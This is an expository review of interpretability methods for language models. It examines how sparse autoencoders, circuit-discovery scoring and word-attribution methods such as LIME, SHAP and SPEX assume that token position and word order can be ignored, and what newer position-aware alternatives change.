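Blocks still assume that each concept fits into a flat subspace with a limited number of dimensions, and researchers must set that limit before training. In DINOv3, the average block used about three dimensions even when it had 16 available, so the limit may matter less than it seems. But that is an average for one image model, and language models may organise their concepts differently.

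## Can a tool treat every position in a text alike?

A sparse autoencoder encodes each token's activation without using the activations of the tokens around it. Many methods for finding circuits ignore position in another way, by giving each connection in the model a single score for the whole text. But language models do use position, for example to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Whether a tool can safely ignore position depends on how much the model's computation changes from one part of a text to the next.

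### What a sum over tokens assumes

For a text of T tokens, the autoencoder's training loss is

Σₜ (‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)),

where t runs over the tokens. Each term is the usual loss for one activation x, made up of its reconstruction error and a penalty on its latents z. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. We could shuffle the activations, or mix them with activations from other texts, and the loss would stay the same. Shuffling the words before the model reads them is another matter, because that would change the activations themselves.

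Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, use Bayes' rule to work out what this loss assumes about concepts. By that rule, the probability of the latents given the activations is proportional to P(x | z)·P(z). The first factor measures how well the latents explain the activations. The second is the prior, or how probable the latents were before anyone saw the activations. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of two terms, like the loss. The squared error matches the first term if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, so the penalty must match the second:

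P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λΣₜR(zₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

This prior is a product of identical factors, one per token, so each token's latents are drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose a latent for cooking is active on 1% of tokens. Under this prior, the chance that it is active on both of two neighbouring tokens is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. In real text the chance is probably not far below 1%, because a recipe is about cooking from beginning to end.

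The expected number of active latents is also the same at every position. TopK is the strictest, with exactly k active latents at each token. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so the number at each token can vary, but the average under its prior is still the same at every position.

The prior allows a latent to stay on. If the activations contain information about cooking at 100 tokens in a row, the cooking latent can fire at all 100. But each time it incurs the full penalty or takes up one of the k places, even if it was already active at the previous token. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute the many latents that respond to something superficial, such as a full stop or the word "The" at the start of a sentence, to the fact that the prior ignores sequence. They find this more plausible than the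 alternative explanation that language models contain little beyond such patterns.

### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues tested the prior against activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took the activations at, say, token 50 of many different texts, scaled them to length 1, and calculated

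1 / (average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over pairs of texts).

If each activation lies along one of k equally common, perpendicular directions, two activations share a direction with probability 1/k and otherwise have an inner product of zero. The average is then 1/k, and the estimate is k.

The estimate rose steadily with position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the positions within each text to build a stationary surrogate, artificial data whose statistics don't depend on position. The estimate for the surrogate was nearly constant, so the rise comes from the activations' order in the text.

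Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations need more concepts to explain them. Their measurement supports this less directly than it seems to, because it compares different texts. If every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn from the same two across all texts at token 2 and from 50 by token 200, the estimate would rise from 2 to 50, even though one active latent per token would be enough throughout. Texts do diverge as they go on, so some of the rise may come from greater variety between texts rather than more concepts in each activation.

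The evidence against independence is stronger. The researchers compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier and found that the cosine similarities changed with position in the text. For comparison, they replaced the similarity at each distance with its average over the whole text, which removes any dependence on position.

They also measured how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by earlier activations from the same text. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. By chance, 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would account for about 22% of a random vector's squared length. Even so, 80% is hard to reconcile with a prior in which each token's concepts are independent of those before it.

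### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues designed an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It divides each activation into a predictable part, which earlier tokens can account for, and a novel part, which they can't. It works in three steps:

1. It encodes the current activation and all earlier ones with the same linear map and ReLU.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier codes and takes a weighted average of the earlier ones. This average is the predictable code.
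3. It subtracts the part of the activation that the predictable code reconstructs, and gives the remainder to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which returns the novel code.

The sparsity penalty covers only the novel code. In a recipe, the predictable code can therefore keep representing the topic of cooking without adding to the penalty, while the novel code represents the arrival of the word "onion". The independence assumption still applies, but only to the novel code. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this narrower assumption could be wrong too.

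Temporal Feature Analysis, trained on a billion activations from Gemma, explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained 66%. The predictable part explains little of the variance despite its size because it changes slowly.

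To see what each code captures, the researchers separated the activations for short stories into slow and fast components, much like separating bass from treble in a recording. They compared each code with each component using centered kernel alignment, where a score of 1 means that the code and the component have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
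|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Standard autoencoders captured some of both components, but more of the fast one. When the researchers grouped the tokens of a story by their standard autoencoder codes, the groups mostly contained similar words from different parts of the story, such as occurrences of "and". When they used the predictable code, the groups were stretches of the story that roughly matched its events. In 50 stories written by GPT-5 with sudden changes of event, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Standard autoencoder codes had low similarity even within one event.

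The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations with a version of Gemma trained for chat, although the tools had been trained only on activations from the original model. The researchers projected the codes into two dimensions and measured tortuosity, or how much the path through a conversation winds. Tortuosity was about 2 for the predictable code and between 25 and 30 for the novel code and the standard autoencoders. Only the predictable code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

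However, the method partly accounts for the smooth paths. An average over many earlier tokens tends to change slowly regardless of the text, so low tortuosity isn't independent evidence that the model tracks a conversation smoothly. The separation of speakers is better evidence, because averaging wouldn't produce it unless the activations differed between speakers.

### The old man the boat

Garden-path sentences are a harder test. Most people who read "The old man the boat" first take "old man" as a noun phrase, then have to reread "man" as a verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 of these sentences and a control for each, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and compared the averages.

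They reasoned that a model can't determine the correct reading of "man" until it reaches "the boat", so its activations must allow for both readings. The similarities between the phrases should therefore be about the same in both kinds of sentence. They were in the predictable code, but they changed sharply in standard autoencoders and the novel code. In individual examples, grouping words by their predictable codes reproduced the correct structure, while grouping them by standard codes reproduced the misleading one.

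The researchers describe this as correct parsing, but a code that responds only weakly to individual words would also barely change when "old" becomes "sailors". The similarity comparison is therefore consistent with a code that keeps both readings open and with one that is too invariant to register the ambiguity. The examples of correct grouping favour the first explanation, but they are only examples, and nobody intervened on the model to check that it uses this code to parse.

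The researchers did intervene in a different experiment, in which they arranged nine words in a 3 by 3 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The model learned from the walk which words could follow which, and its activations came to resemble the grid. The researchers then edited the model's activation to try to make it predict as if the walk had reached a different word. Edits based on the predictable code changed the next-word predictions to match the grid for four of the nine words. Edits based on the novel code worked for two of those four, and edits based on standard autoencoders worked for none. This is the best evidence that the predictable code contains something the model uses, although the edits failed for five of the nine words.

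### What Temporal Feature Analysis gives up

The novel code is sparse, but nothing limits how many entries of the predictable code are active. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained their own version and found that its decoder used about 3,680 non-zero entries per token on Gemma, compared with about 20 for a standard autoencoder. When limited to the 20 entries that contributed most, their version explained 29% of the variance, while BatchTopK explained 72%. Researchers therefore can't use it to explain a token by naming a few latents, although being able to do so was the main attraction of sparse autoencoders.

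Lubana and colleagues reply that sparsity can be measured differently. The predictable codes have thousands of active entries, but across a text they effectively span only 20 to 30 dimensions, compared with roughly 400 for the novel codes. So the predictable code may have a short description, but one that uses a few shared directions rather than a few named latents.

The two studies also disagree about reconstruction. With all entries available, Luo and colleagues' version explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 70 to 73% for their standard autoencoders. Lubana and colleagues had found no such gap. The attention layer also added about a billion parameters. Lubana and colleagues did little tuning and present the method as an example for others to improve. In some of their runs on Llama, the novel part suddenly began doing all the reconstruction near the end of training, and the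 predictable part contributed nothing. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK fixed this.

### Do standard latents already carry context?

An autoencoder that encodes each token separately can still pick up context, because attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into each activation. Luo and colleagues tested this on standard autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model. After a latent fired at one token, they measured how strongly later activations pointed in its decoder direction, compared with the average for that direction. The signal faded more slowly in real documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents. A latent's earlier outputs also helped reconstruct later activations in real documents, but not in the control.

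Persistence can therefore still appear in standard autoencoders, but the independence prior leaves them no way to represent a latent's activity at one token as a continuation of its activity at another. Luo and colleagues also found that persistence varied greatly between latents, so a single rule for all of them would be wrong too.

Their alternative gives each latent a memory, h, and a learned persistence λ between 0 and 1 (not the λ in the loss):

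hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ,

where aₜ is the latent's ordinary output at token t. The decoder reconstructs the activation from h. On Gemma, a latent for cosmology had λ = 0.918, so without new activity its memory halves about every eight tokens. A latent for the word "In" at the start of a sentence had a λ of about two millionths, so it forgets at once. Most latents were fast. The method adds only one parameter per latent and explained 73% of the variance on Gemma, the same as BatchTopK.

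Luo and colleagues also measured how long the latents preserve a signal, using records of AI agents, some of which had encountered a malicious instruction in an email or web page. They trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later without retraining. The accuracy of probes on standard latents fell towards chance, while probes on the slowest 1% of persistent latents detected the earlier instruction for longer. A memory that halves every eight tokens would fade long before 350 tokens had passed. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the slow latents also keep firing because the model's later activations still contain the earlier context. The slow latents were harder to describe automatically, scoring 0.79 on Gemma compared with 0.89 for the fast ones.

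Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues choose in advance which latents should be slow. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level features and add a loss term that encourages these to have similar outputs on neighbouring tokens and different outputs on tokens from other texts. They found that this group was much better than standard latents for predicting the subject of an exam question, with little or no loss of information about grammar. But Luo and colleagues found that the two preset groups didn't differ clearly in how long their signals persisted. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) raises the more basic objection that such an autoencoder still learns to reproduce individual token states, and proposes working with chunks of text instead.

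### One score for every position

Circuit discovery involves a similar sum. In one task, a model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Circuit discovery tries to find which connections, or edges, between the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks matter for the answer.

The direct way to test an edge is to replace what it carries with what it carries on a counterfactual text, here one in which the war starts in 1701, and measure the change in the output. The output measure M might be the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. Testing every edge separately is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates all the changes at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

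(z*ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ∇ᵥM,

where zᵤ is u's output on the original text, z*ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to v's input. If u's output changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The same edge exists at every token and has a different score at each. Automatic methods usually add these scores and then keep the edge at all positions or remove it from all. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can go wrong.

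Cancellation happens when an edge's scores at different tokens have opposite signs. An edge that scores 8 at one token and −7 at another has a total of 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 at a single token, and the method may miss it. Overestimation happens when small scores at many tokens add up. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 20 tokens has a total of 10, so it ranks above an edge that scores 6 at the one token where the decisive step happens.

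The researchers measured both cancellation and overestimation in GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges twice, first by the sum of their absolute scores, which can't cancel, and then after letting scores of opposite sign cancel within each text. To measure overestimation, they compared the ranking by the sum of absolute scores with a ranking that used only each edge's largest score in a text. The controls show how much a ranking changes when only the sample of texts changes.

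| Edges compared | Differ through cancellation | Control | Differ through overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

So how one adds up the positions makes a difference, and it is largest for the edges researchers care about most. But the table doesn't establish which ranking is right. A total of 1 for the edge that scores 8 and −7 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of patching that edge at every token at once. It is misleading only if the reader takes it to mean that the edge does almost nothing. To decide which ranking finds better circuits, one has to build the circuits and test them.

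### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues extended edge attribution patching to score each edge separately at each token. The standard formula still applies to edges within one token, but it doesn't cover the edges that attention creates between different tokens, so those have to be handled separately.

An attention head at token t uses its own query and the keys and values of all tokens up to t. The new method replaces one of these vectors with its counterfactual version, recalculates the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient. For example, suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 5, so its output is 1.7. Replacing the first value with 3 raises the output by 1.2, to 2.9. If the gradient is 0.5, the score is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Replacing a key or the query would change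 the weights instead.

The method then builds the circuit backwards from the model's answer, at each step adding the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into the circuit so far. Each token has its own copies of the edges, so there are far more to choose from. An average sentence in the Mary and John task has about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama 3 8B.

Haklay and colleagues tested the circuits on 500 new examples per task. Their stricter measure of faithfulness was how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's. On the task about the dates of wars, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-agnostic ones and were about as faithful. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a position-agnostic circuit has to keep each edge at every token, including tokens where the edge does nothing. The criticism of position-agnostic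 circuits is that they contain so much that the task doesn't need.

### Texts of different lengths

The sentences about wars all have the same number of tokens, so position 9 always has the same role. Most datasets aren't like this. If one sentence is about "the war" and another about "the Black Plague", every later token shifts position, and averaging at position 9 would mix the scores of unrelated words.

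The solution is a schema that divides every text into the same ordered list of labelled spans, such as subject, start year and final word. "War" and "Black Plague" both belong to the subject span. The method scores the edges between individual tokens, adds up the scores for each pair of spans, averages these sums across all texts, and builds one circuit out of spans. To test the circuit on a particular text, it maps the spans back to that text's tokens.

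Writing schemas by hand is tedious, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them and apply them to each text. Claude did better when they also marked the tokens that the analysed model's output was most sensitive to. It then split the start year into its first two and last two digits, as the human schema did, whereas without the marks it put all four digits in one span and small circuits were less faithful. Circuits found with the schemas Claude wrote using the marks were generally as faithful as those found with human schemas. All the schemas, with or without marks, gave faithful circuits at much smaller sizes than the position-agnostic method did.

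Haklay and colleagues studied circuits in Llama 3 8B using sentences that test for gender bias, such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". Here "she" refers to the doctor, but the model usually chose the nurse in sentences like this. The researchers kept only the examples it got wrong. Small circuits nevertheless often gave the correct answer, and the biased answer returned as the circuits grew. This effect was stronger when the method distinguished positions. Some parts of the circuits may support the correct answer and others the biased one, but the researchers didn't examine the parts individually.

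Schemas only partly remove the assumption that every position can be treated alike. Within a span such as "Black Plague", the method still treats the tokens as interchangeable and adds up scores that can cancel. The spans must also appear in the same order in every text. In the Mary and John task, the person who receives the drink comes first in some sentences and second in others, so the researchers had to treat these as two datasets. There is also no standard for a good schema. On Llama, Claude's schemas did slightly better than the human one, which researchers had designed for GPT-2.

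### When averaging over positions does little harm

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe a case in which treating all positions alike lost little. They studied a copying task in which a sequence of tokens begins to repeat and the model has to continue it, as in A B C D … A B C, where the answer is D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges but were largely interchangeable. Their method made one decision per edge for all positions, so they checked whether this had hidden differences in where the model used each edge.

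They recalculated the scores for each token separately, using a more accurate version of edge attribution patching. Between 64 and 74% of the total absolute score was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. When they added up the signed scores across positions, only 7 to 13% of the total absolute score cancelled. An edge with scores of 95 and −5, for example, loses 10%, which would seldom change its rank much. The edges that two circuits shared also had nearly the same distribution of scores over positions (average cosine similarity of at least 0.978), whether the circuits came from common or rare tokens.

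These percentages don't contradict the 17.1% in GPT-2 small, which counts edges that drop out of the top 1% on a different task. A modest total loss can also include a large loss for a few edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a small but consistent difference between common and rare tokens in how the shared edges' scores were distributed across positions. They didn't search for new circuits with separate decisions at each position, so they can't rule out that such circuits would differ in function.

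Averaging suits their task. The original and counterfactual texts differ at only five tokens, so every position before those tokens scores exactly zero. Most of the remaining score falls on one token, so the sum is close to that token's score. Averaging is riskier when the answer depends on different steps at different tokens. In the Mary and John task, earlier researchers who worked out the circuit by hand had to distinguish five token roles, with separate roles for the two mentions of John.

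Sparse autoencoders that encode each token separately are a reasonable choice for finding latents that detect a word, a piece of code or a punctuation mark, because these carry little information that persists across tokens. They may also suit later layers. When Lubana and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis about four-fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that in its later layers a model discards context that could interfere with choosing the next token. If so, the independence assumption is most misleading in the early and middle layers.

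## Can each word's influence be summed up in one score?

Edge attribution patching scores the connections inside a model. Other attribution methods score the words of the input, so researchers can highlight the ones that mattered. In a film review that a model classifies as positive, "thrilling" might score 0.8 and "the" 0.01. The scores are easy to read, but they treat each word as contributing separately to a total.

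### How a prediction becomes a list of scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n words of a text, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of word i is

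φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of words without i. Revealing the words one at a time, in every possible sequence, and averaging the change in output when word i appears gives the same number. The words keep their places in the text throughout. A text of n words has 2ⁿ such sets, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample, usually with a method called SHAP.

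Gradients can also serve as word scores. They describe only tiny changes, and the effects of several changes that small simply add up.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, point out that all three approaches either fit an additive model or invite the reader to assume one:

output = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ),

where b is a constant offset and w(tᵢ) is the weight of token i. If "thrilling" has a weight of 0.8, removing it should lower the output by 0.8, whatever other words are present. Reordering the terms doesn't change the sum. The methods calculate new weights for every text, so "thrilling" can score differently in two reviews. The additive assumption covers only the altered versions of one text.

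*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where one score per word can mislead: "Her acting never fails to impress." Suppose a model's output is 0 with both "never" and "fails" hidden, −1 with only one of them visible, and 1 with both visible. Revealing "never" first changes the output by −1, and revealing it second changes it by 2, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The value for "fails" is also 0.5. Hiding only "never" lowers the output from 1 to −1, but a reader going by its score would expect 0.5.

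### Why attention doesn't add up

Leemann and colleagues prove that the mismatch follows from the transformer architecture. In a one-layer transformer reading a text that repeats one token, such as "perfect", the attention head takes a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights that sum to one. With one copy, the average is the value vector v. With two copies, it is ½v + ½v, which is still v. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input and gives the same output. An additive model with baseline b and a score w for the token has to give b + w for one copy, b + 2w for two and b + 3w for three. These outputs can be equal only if w is zero.

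By the proposition, no one-layer transformer can equal an additive model on all texts up to a maximum length of two or more, unless the additive model is constant or depends only on the first token. The argument extends to more layers because identical tokens leave the first layer as identical vectors, so the same reasoning applies to the next layer.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. With them, two copies of "perfect" are no longer identical, and a network could in principle count them. BERT also places a special token at the start of each text. If every token gets equal attention, one, two and three copies of "perfect" receive 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of the total, so the average changes with the number of copies. But for the model to behave additively, its later layers would have to turn these fractions back into 1, 2 and 3, and do the equivalent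 for every possible mixture of words. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of a reasonable size can't learn this.

They tested the claim on standard models with positional embeddings. They made texts from a vocabulary of ten words, each with a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and labeled each text at random, with probabilities that depended on the sum of its words' weights. A fully connected network learned the additive rule fairly well. But BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however often the word "perfect" appeared, and adding layers didn't help.

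The true weight of "perfect" was 1.5, but SHAP gave each copy too high a score in short texts and too low a score in long ones. Suppose the model outputs 3 for any number of copies and 0 for an empty text. SHAP divides the 3 equally among the copies, so one copy scores 3, two score 1.5 each, and ten score 0.3 each. These scores are right about the model, which responds less to each extra copy, but they would mislead a scientist who trained the model in order to learn how the words affect the labels.

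The theorem shows that a transformer can't be additive over all texts, but LIME only needs an additive model to approximate the transformer well on altered versions of one text. The theorem is therefore less damaging than it may sound, though the quality of the approximation still has to be measured.

### Two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), copies the averaging step of attention. Each token has a value v and an importance s, and

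output = Σᵢ αᵢv(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

The value is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance determines how much it counts beside other tokens. Suppose "great" has value 3 and importance 2, while "the" has value 1 and importance 0. Together, the two tokens produce an output of 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76. Removing "the" raises the output to 3, even though "the" alone gives a positive output. In a real review, the researchers found that "the" had a positive value and very low importance. Adding the same constant to every importance leaves the formula's output unchanged, so the researchers fix the total importance to make the scores unique.

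To measure fidelity, they removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method. The test suited the version of SLALOM they used, which had been fitted to texts with random tokens removed, although LIME and SHAP also learn from texts with hidden words. On a standard test that uses only the ranking of the words, SLALOM and SHAP had the same average score. One number per word may therefore be enough to rank the words, but the second number helps predict how much the output will change.

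SLALOM also has limits. It averages the values of individual words, and an average always lies between the values it combines. If "never" and "fails" each give −1 alone, SLALOM must also give −1 for the pair. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. Reordering the words doesn't change its output either.

### Words that act together

Another approach keeps the sum but adds terms for combinations of words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, define the interaction of a set S as

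I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′),

where S′ runs over all subsets of S. In the example above, "never" and "fails" each have a term of −1, and the pair has a term of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. The three terms add up to 1, the correct output. The Shapley value divides the pair's 3 equally between the two words, which is how each gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

If the sum includes a term for every set of words, it matches the model's output on every masked version of the text. Qin and colleagues present this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it is a weak one, because a text of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, and 2ⁿ adjustable terms can match any 2ⁿ outputs. Their finding that the largest 3 to 5% of the terms closely reproduced the outputs of the models they checked is better evidence.

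Kang and colleagues measured how much accuracy the extra terms add. Their method, SPEX, searches for a small set of important word combinations without testing every combination. They hid random words in film reviews and compared how well each explanation predicted the output of a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. A negative R² means that an explanation predicted the output less accurately than always guessing the average.

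| Words in review | SHAP | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | −3.94 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The way Shapley values add up helps explain SHAP's collapse. Suppose a long review is so one-sided that any half of its words gives the same output as the whole, 1, while a blank text gives 0. The Shapley values must add up to 1, so they predict about 0.5 for half the words. A constant guess of 1 would be far more accurate, because the model's output hardly varies. Estimation error may add to the problem in long texts.

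LIME did much better than SHAP, so an additive model is often a tolerable approximation. The benefit of modeling interactions also varied. When a small Llama model answered questions that required combining facts from 8 to 15 sentences, LIME's R² was 0.38 and SPEX's was 0.87. With 64 to 127 sentences, the scores were 0.53 and 0.63. On arithmetic and counting questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, the scores were only 0.43 and 0.48.

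*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage with larger Llama models and a model that matches images with captions. Explanations with interactions were about 15 to 25% more faithful than additive ones. The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX. The paper also reports that important combinations usually contain smaller important combinations, which helps explain why scores for single words often pick out some of the words that matter.

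An explanation that includes interactions isn't necessarily longer than one that scores each word. For the longest reviews, SPEX used about 82 terms on average, far fewer than one per word. But the terms are harder to read, and Kang and colleagues concede that going through them by hand can be slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. On the question-answering data, they checked it against human annotations that mark relevant passages but not how those passages combine.

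Interactions can also be unstable. Qin and colleagues slightly changed the wording around a multiple-choice question, such as by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one case, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the models shown, most of the large interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved, even when the answer stayed the same.

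Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the model, but part of the effect may come from the measure. An interaction of four words combines 16 outputs, so if each output shifts independently by a typical amount ε, the interaction shifts by about √16·ε, or 4ε. Kang and colleagues warn that interactions defined this way can amplify noise, which is why SPEX uses a different set of terms.

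### What a list of scores can't say about order

Hiding a word doesn't change the order of the others, so the scores for "The doctors visited the lawyers" come from texts in which "doctors" still comes before "lawyers". But the list of scores can't show that the order mattered.

Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, showed this by training models on sequences of eight symbols. One model detected whether a sequence began with a repeated symbol, another whether any two neighbours matched, and another whether any symbol appeared twice. All three output yes for sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7. Their ordinary Shapley explanations were identical, with the first two symbols sharing the credit equally and the rest scoring zero. A reader couldn't tell from these scores that moving the second 1 to the end would change two of the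 three outputs.

They solve this by treating each word's position as an extra player, so a text of n words has 2n scores. Hiding a position means shuffling that word with others whose positions are also hidden. The new scores distinguished all three models.

The distinction mattered for a real task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT often misclassified "The doctors visited the lawyers" as implying "The lawyers visited the doctors". Lu and Datta examined two retrained versions that made this mistake less often. On such pairs, both had the same ordinary Shapley values, which suggested that both had overcome the problem. The order-sensitive scores suggested that one version, trained on reversed sentences, had merely learned to treat shared words as evidence against implication. To check, Lu and Datta tested both versions on whether a sentence implies itself. The one trained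 on reversed sentences was right only 64% of the time, compared with 94% for the other.

A score can also be zero because a word is in the wrong place. In an example from *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill et al., 2025), a player draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves have value only as a left-right pair. Hiding items never moves a hat past the bag, so every item has a Shapley value of zero. *OrdShap* averages over reorderings and gives each item one score for its presence and another for the effect of moving it later.

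They applied this to a model that predicts from medical records whether a patient will stay in hospital for at least three days. In one record, SHAP gave a routine bedside glucose test a high score. The new scores attributed most of its effect to its position late in the record. Someone who saw only the SHAP score could easily conclude that the test's presence mattered rather than its position.

### Averaging activations over a text

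Researchers also discard order when they average a text's activations into one vector and train a probe on the result. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector p to each word's embedding e before the first layer. For "dog bit man", the average of the vectors entering that layer is

[e(dog) + e(bit) + e(man) + p₁ + p₂ + p₃]/3.

"Man bit dog" has the same average. Each vector contains its word's position, but no probe can recover who bit whom from the average. Such a probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the activations contain no information about order.

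In later layers, attention has already combined each word with its context, so the two averages usually differ. How much information about word order the averages retain depends on the model and the layer.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, without any position information. On PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning, it scored 57.2%, compared with 94.5% for the normal model and 56.6% for one that started from random weights. These scores show the effect on a model rather than on a probe, but a probe would face the same limit wherever averaging removed all trace of order.

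### When models ignored word order

In the early 2020s, several studies found the opposite mismatch, where people assumed that models relied on grammar but the models mostly didn't. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in examples that BERT-type classifiers had answered correctly. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, 75 to 90% of the answers stayed the same. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance.

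LIME's scores also barely changed on four of the six tasks when the words were shuffled. The models for those tasks did not owe their success to a command of syntax, so scores that ignore word order left out little about them.

Sinha and colleagues went further and pretrained a model on data in which the words of every sentence were shuffled. After fine-tuning on normal text, it averaged only 3.3 percentage points below the ordinary model and scored 89.7% on PAWS. It had learned which words occur together in pretraining, and it could learn much of what it needed about word order in fine-tuning. It also did well on some trained probes for syntax, so doing well on such probes was weak evidence that a model had learned grammar in pretraining.

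Newer models are harder to summarise. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that shuffling the input almost always lowers the accuracy of large language models, though less so on short, clearly defined questions. Yet *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) finds that models can often explain a scrambled expression correctly while failing to restore its exact order. So if a model gives the same answer before and after shuffling, it may not use order for that task, or it may use order when it is available and rely on the words alone when it isn't.

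### What Shapley values promise

Kang and colleagues, whose table shows SHAP performing badly, also give the best defence of it. Shapley values are "only efficient", meaning that they add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for a blank one. They were not designed to predict the output when half the words are removed. They are the only scores that add up in this way, give equal credit to interchangeable words, give zero to words that never change the output, and, when two outputs are added, equal the sum of the scores for each output.

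Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), for example, uses them to measure how far models that take both images and text depend on language alone. But if an answer requires both a word and a part of the image, the formula gives each half the credit for their interaction. This equal split is a convention and can't show that either would have had any effect alone.

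Another argument against judging explanations by random masking is that a review with half its words missing is unlike anything most models see in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes calling an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that training has prepared the model to handle. By that standard, some of SHAP's errors on heavily masked reviews matter less. But the standard also casts doubt on the Shapley values themselves, because the formula computes them from the same kind of masked text.

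Some attribution scores fail even to rank words by their influence. *ICE* (2026) tested gradient and attention scores by deleting words, and the scores did worse than chance in 18 of 56 English tests. Most of these failures involved gradients, which gave the highest scores to words such as "the" at the start of a sentence rather than to the words that mattered for the task.

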